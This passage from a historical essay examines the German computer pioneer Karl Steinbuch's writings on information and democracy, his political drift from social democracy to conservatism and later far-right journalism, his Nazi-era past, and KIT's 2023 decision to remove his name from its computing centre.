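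Schmolke rejected the idea of putting someone in charge of the flow of information to deal with overload. Engineers build dams against too much water and fuses against too much current, he wrote, but modern democracy became possible only when the obstacles to information came down. He accepted that people receive only fragments of what is on offer, but thought it mattered a great deal whether chance and their own choices picked the fragments or an Orwellian "Big Brother" did. He was also wary of putting more and more citizens on committees that would share in editorial decisions, because he expected this to reduce freedom without improving the selection.

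Informational inadequacy is a further reason to agree with Schmolke, because a supervisor of the news would have the same limited mind as everyone else. Schmolke's remedies were better training for journalists and more competent audiences. He wanted individuals to decide what to publish and what to read, even if many of them decided badly. Steinbuch also connected technology with freedom, in a *Handelsblatt* article of January 1976 on fixing "liberality in the hardware" and in the essay *Informationstechnik und Liberalität* (1980) ("Information Technology and Liberality").

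## The 1989 book and the dispute over Steinbuch's turn

Five years before *Die desinformierte Gesellschaft*, Steinbuch published *Unsere manipulierte Demokratie* ("Our Manipulated Democracy", 1984). Its subtitle was the question of whether Germans had to live with "the left-wing lie". According to KIT-Archiv, it was a bestseller in which he criticised the political views of the novelist Heinrich Böll. Böll had started the argument about the Baader-Meinhof group in January 1972, the year he won the Nobel Prize for literature. Steinbuch's open letter about the "poisoning" of society dates from the same month.

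"Lie" was a stronger word than "errors", which Steinbuch had used in a section heading in *Maßlos informiert*. People can make errors honestly, but anyone who accuses Böll of lying has to find a statement of fact that Böll knew to be false. A foolish political opinion would not be enough. Steinbuch would have a better case if he argued that readers may trust a Nobel laureate on terrorism or economics because they admire his novels. A false belief can spread this way without anybody inventing it on purpose, so "illusion" would have been the fairer word.

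Steinbuch published *Schluß mit der ideologischen Verwüstung!* (1986) ("An End to Ideological Devastation!") with the successor to the firm that had published *Kurskorrektur*. He subtitled it a plea for reason "lying fallow". Librarians catalogued it under the left, ideology and *Gesinnungsethik*, the sociologist Max Weber's term for an ethics that judges actions by the conviction behind them, with little regard for their consequences. These headings don't show how Steinbuch argued. If he did accuse the left of *Gesinnungsethik*, it was a more promising charge than lying, because a sincere person can do a lot of harm by ignoring consequences.

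### The correction of 1989

*The (dis)informed society* (2020), an essay in ZHAW Impact, the magazine of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, describes the change in two sentences. According to the essay, Steinbuch corrected his 1966 picture of an objective and rational society in 1989 and advocated a second enlightenment. Its reading list includes the 1966 book but not the 1989 one, so the essay is weak evidence for anything beyond the general direction of the correction.

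Steinbuch's 1966 forecast covered both machines and people, and according to the essay, his correction concerns the part about people. He had little reason to withdraw the technical part, because by 1989 West Germans could already call up information from distant computers over the telephone line, roughly as he had predicted. But he had been wrong to expect that people with such access would also become more objective.

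It is less clear whom Steinbuch held responsible in the 1989 book. His books of 1984 and 1986 make the left an obvious candidate, and the German word *desinformieren* usually implies misleading people deliberately. But he had also written about the limits of the human mind, for which nobody is to blame, so any answer based on the earlier books is a guess.

The Zurich essay blames online platforms for selling their users' attention and supplying each user with a separate truth, which leaves less room for compromise. None of these companies existed in 1989. Steinbuch's phrase evidently suits people whose complaints are quite different from his, which helps explain why it still sounds current, but that doesn't mean he predicted social media.

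The call for a second enlightenment implies that Steinbuch had kept the aim of 1966 and given up only the belief that technology would achieve it. In 1784 the philosopher Immanuel Kant described enlightenment as the courage to use one's own understanding without guidance from somebody else. But if people can take in only a little, as Steinbuch maintained, they have to accept most of what they know on trust. He was well placed to see this difficulty. Two section headings in *Maßlos informiert* refer to "the limits of enlightenment" and to "criticism and trust", so he had been thinking about both subjects for at least eleven years.

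A second enlightenment could therefore mean teaching people to judge better whom to trust. That would be modest and sensible, and it would leave them free to reach conclusions Steinbuch disliked. It could also mean that people who already see clearly should instruct the rest. The public would then need some way to tell enlighteners from manipulators, because Steinbuch's opponents on the left were equally sure that they were the enlighteners.

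### Gloomy about people, hopeful about machines

Readers who call Steinbuch a cultural pessimist mean that he believed his society's values, judgement or institutions were in decline, and much evidence supports them. In 1972 he thought the political system might collapse like a house of cards, and by 1986 he was writing of devastation. His *Eigenes 9* (1974), a folder of manuscripts, contains a lecture to a Hamburg club on the country's "intellectual climate" and two versions of a piece for the television channel ZDF called "The Unconscious State".

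Two books and a public office support the other side of the dispute. In 1980 Steinbuch published *Diese verdammte Technik* ("This Damned Technology"), subtitled "Facts against Demagogues". KIT-Archiv lists among the contributors Theodor Heuss, West Germany's first president, and Friedrich Dessauer, a physicist and philosopher of technology. Both men had died in 1963, so Steinbuch must have reprinted older texts. The archive also lists Albert Speer. If this was Hitler's armaments minister and not his son, an architect of the same name, he was an odd choice for a defence of technology, since he had used forced labour to keep his factories running.

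The subtitle of Steinbuch's *Die rechte Zukunft* (1981) is directed against both "progress mania" and pessimism. *Rechte* can mean "proper" or "right-wing", and Steinbuch may have enjoyed the ambiguity. A year later Lothar Späth, the Christian Democratic premier of Baden-Württemberg, set up a research commission of 28 people from science and business, chaired by Steinbuch. They had to write guidelines for developing the state through new technology, research funding and the transfer of university research into industry. Steinbuch's acceptance of the job suggests that he had not given up on his country.

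Rothenhäusler's *Die Debatte um die Technikfeindlichkeit in der BRD in den 1980er Jahren* (2013) describes the dispute around these activities. Politicians, employers' associations and journalists claimed that a new "hostility to technology" had spread through much of West German society and endangered its prosperity. They saw it in young people, the trade unions, the SPD and the Greens.

In that quarrel, defending technology often also meant complaining about the culture. Someone who thinks engineers are doing well and the public has turned against them out of ignorance or ideology is pessimistic about people, even if optimistic about technology. The 1980 book is therefore weaker evidence against the label than it first appears, and the commission, which dealt with innovation, is not much stronger evidence.

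The better objection to calling Steinbuch a pessimist is that he went on proposing remedies. A pessimist in the strict sense expects decline to continue whatever anyone does, and so would see no point in a second enlightenment. Steinbuch's *Neue Arbeitswelt und falsche Weltbilder* (1987) ("The New World of Work and False World Views") appeared in a volume on what employers and trade unions were demanding of the new working world, which suggests that he still hoped to persuade people. He also contributed *Gesellschaftspolitik und neue Medien* (1984), an essay on social policy and the new media, to a collection on a subject that the sociologist Erwin Scheuch also wrote about that year. It seems most accurate to call Steinbuch an alarmed critic of his culture who still thought it could recover.

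### Break or continuity

Several facts suggest that Steinbuch broke with his earlier views. In 1968 he was a democratic socialist who opposed the reactionary *Hinterwelt*. By 1984 he had changed parties and opposed the left. In 1989 he corrected the forecast that had helped to make him famous.

People who see continuity in Steinbuch's thought point to how he explained disagreement. In 1966 he thought ideologies were left over from an age without tested knowledge, in 1968 he called German intelligence "wrongly programmed", and in 1984 he wrote of a lie. None of these explanations leaves much room for opponents who know the same facts but have other interests or want a different kind of society. Steinbuch seems to have treated political disagreement as a fault to be found, much as an engineer treats a failed circuit.

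Klaus Nippert, the archivist, supports this reading in KIT's 2017 tribute. He describes Steinbuch's view of politics as decidedly industry-oriented and says Steinbuch thought little of the reform programmes of the 1960s. Steinbuch also held the view, common at the time, that nature conservation slowed economic development. This would have put him at odds with the Greens of the 1980s even if he had not changed his mind. In October 1970, when he was still close to the SPD, Steinbuch prepared a talk called "The Technical Intelligentsia as a Political Force" for the DAG, a white-collar trade union. The title could refer to engineers who vote and organise like everybody else or to engineers who govern, and only the second meaning would be technocratic.

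Steinbuch wrote public letters to a chancellor, debated Social Democrats in front of an audience and carefully kept his hostile mail. This is weaker evidence against a lasting distrust of open political conflict than his writing in favour of democracy, because people also fight in public when they think there is one right answer and somebody is blocking it. In 1968 he argued that everyone has a right to take part in decisions, and in May 1974 he wrote a "Plea for Our Liberal *Rechtsstaat*". A *Rechtsstaat*, or state bound by law, protects people who disagree with the government, though it can do so without giving them much of a share in decisions.

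The historian Anton F. Guhl wrote the main study of Steinbuch's politics, which H-Soz-Kult lists in the 2020 contents of the journal *Technikgeschichte*. Its English title refers to the "Course Corrections of a Technocrat" and places his "Rightist Turn" after 1970. The title fits both sides of the dispute, since a technocrat can change course and remain a technocrat. That is probably the best way to see Steinbuch, whose habits of thought lasted while his allies and enemies changed. Those habits can't explain where he ended up politically, because many planners who shared them stayed in the SPD or the CDU for the rest of their lives.

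### When he moved to the right

Guhl dates Steinbuch's turn to the right after 1970. KIT (2023) states that he held moderate views during his "scientifically creative phase" and turned to far-right positions after he retired in 1980. The two accounts differ by about a decade, but a turn to the right is not necessarily a turn to the far right. A conservative may dislike much about a liberal democracy and still accept its rules and the equal standing of its citizens. The far right puts the nation or an ethnic group above that equality, and its extremist wing opposes the constitutional order itself. Steinbuch could have become a conservative in the 1970s and moved to the far right later.

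The dates fit that sequence. Steinbuch was advising the SPD in 1971 and joined the CDU's side in 1972, an ordinary change between two large democratic parties. His fears about young revolutionaries were exaggerated, but he presented himself as a defender of the constitution. So Guhl is right that the turn began while Steinbuch still held his chair. KIT's phrase is also rather vague. If his creative phase ended in the mid-1960s, when, as Seefried found, he had lost touch with his field, the moderate years were over well before he retired.

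Steinbuch's connection with the Studienzentrum Weikersheim, a conservative study centre in Baden-Württemberg, is harder to interpret. KIT-Archiv keeps a separate class of his papers for it among the files on his political activities, so it was more than a passing contact. The class heading gives no dates, which matters because the centre's reputation changed a good deal.

Hans Filbinger founded the Studienzentrum Weikersheim in September 1979, a year after resigning as the state's premier over his past as a naval judge under the Nazis. He wanted a "spiritual and moral renewal" in response to the student movement of 1968. Maegerle, in *Studienzentrum Weikersheim*, a highly critical history, concedes that for ten years the media treated the centre as liberal-conservative and open to the world. Späth sat on its board of trustees, former federal president Karl Carstens supported it, and even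 Gerhard Schröder, later a Social Democratic chancellor, took part.

Alfred Schickel, one of the centre's speakers, had written that historians no longer seriously defended the figure of six million murdered Jews. In May 1985 a Social Democratic member of parliament cancelled his own appearance when he learned of Schickel's role. In July 1989 the magazine *Stern* revealed that Rolf Schlierer, a spokesman for the far-right party Die Republikaner, had belonged to the centre's board of trustees since 1987. Filbinger tried to persuade him to leave the party and stay at the centre, but Schlierer refused and the centre expelled him. Maegerle found that far-right speakers continued to appear there in the following years, alongside well-known Christian Democrats.

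In 1993 left-wing members of parliament asked the federal government about the matter, and it replied that September (Deutscher Bundestag, *Das Studienzentrum Weikersheim und der Rechtsextremismus*, 1993). Their question quoted an article by Maegerle about that year's congress, so it does not independently confirm his account.

The significance of Steinbuch's link with the Weikersheim centre depends on its dates. A conservative professor who went there in 1980 was in respectable company, but one who was still going in 1993 must have known who else was on the programme. Without dates, the link supports the view that Steinbuch had become a committed conservative, and it shows that he was close to a place where conservatives met the far right. In 1995 the political scientist Richard Stöss associated him with the New Right (*Neue Rechte*), a current of right-wing intellectuals and groups that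 also operated largely between conservatism and the far right.

The clearest evidence of a far-right position is the journalism of Steinbuch's last years. KIT reported in 2017 that he regularly published articles "in high old age" in magazines close to the National Democratic Party (NPD). In January of that year, the Federal Constitutional Court had found the party's aims hostile to the constitution. The university named neither the magazines nor the years, but Steinbuch turned 75 in 1992 and died in 2005, which suggests the articles date from the 1990s or later. He need not have agreed with everything in these magazines, and a single article might have been a misjudgement, but by writing for them regularly he chose to associate with them.

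Steinbuch's far-right positions probably came at least ten years after his retirement and twenty or more after his break with the SPD. *Die desinformierte Gesellschaft* appeared between that break and the far-right positions, so its date alone is poor evidence of whether the book was far-right or moderate.

### The Nazi years and the computing centre

Guhl's research also covers Steinbuch's early adulthood, when he joined the Nazi student league and the Nazi Party. According to KIT-Archiv, he served during the war in France and then in Russia, finally as a first lieutenant commanding a battery. From early 1944 he developed direction finders for the navy and later worked on a one-man torpedo. KIT reports Guhl's finding that the young Steinbuch "identified" with unacceptable acts of war, but does not say which acts or how he expressed this.

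Steinbuch had been a Nazi party member himself, so his 1968 attack on thinkers who had not resisted the Nazis may have been hypocritical. He may also have been angry at his teachers, whom he blamed for what he had believed at twenty. His warnings in the 1960s against doctrines of racial superiority and his support for Brandt's party fit the second explanation a little better, although such views also helped his career in those years.

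Steinbuch's early record makes his last years less surprising, but it doesn't show that he was on the far right all along. For several decades in between, he argued publicly for other things, first as a man of the left and then as a conservative. Private letters or notes from the 1950s and 1960s would be needed to show that he had merely kept quiet about far-right views.

KIT named its computing centre after Steinbuch in 2008. In 2017 it held a ceremony for his hundredth birthday, which his former institute describes in KIT's *Celebration of the 100th birthday of Karl Steinbuch*. Hasso Plattner, a founder of the software company SAP who had written his diploma thesis under Steinbuch in 1968, gave a talk called "From the learning matrix to deep learning". KIT's president, Holger Hanselka, said in its tribute that the university did not share the political views Steinbuch had held in old age,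 but that this did not diminish its gratitude for his life's work.

On 10 November 2023 KIT announced that it was dropping Steinbuch's name, citing Guhl's findings on the Nazi era. It called the findings new, though Guhl's article had come out three years earlier. Steinbuch's articles in magazines close to the NPD were already known in 2017 but had not led KIT to drop the name. Hanselka's position had depended on separating Steinbuch's politics in old age from his earlier engineering work, which became harder once there was also a compromising record from before that work.

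The university has also sharpened its language. In 2017 it wrote that Steinbuch had turned increasingly to "the right side of the political spectrum". KIT's *Preventing Extremism* (2024), the announcement of a conference marking the renaming of the computing centre, calls the same development a "turn to right-wing extremism". Nippert, who in 2017 had placed Steinbuch's earlier ideas about politics within the normal range of their time, organised the conference. The centre has been called the Scientific Computing Center since 1 January 2024, a name that let it keep its initials.
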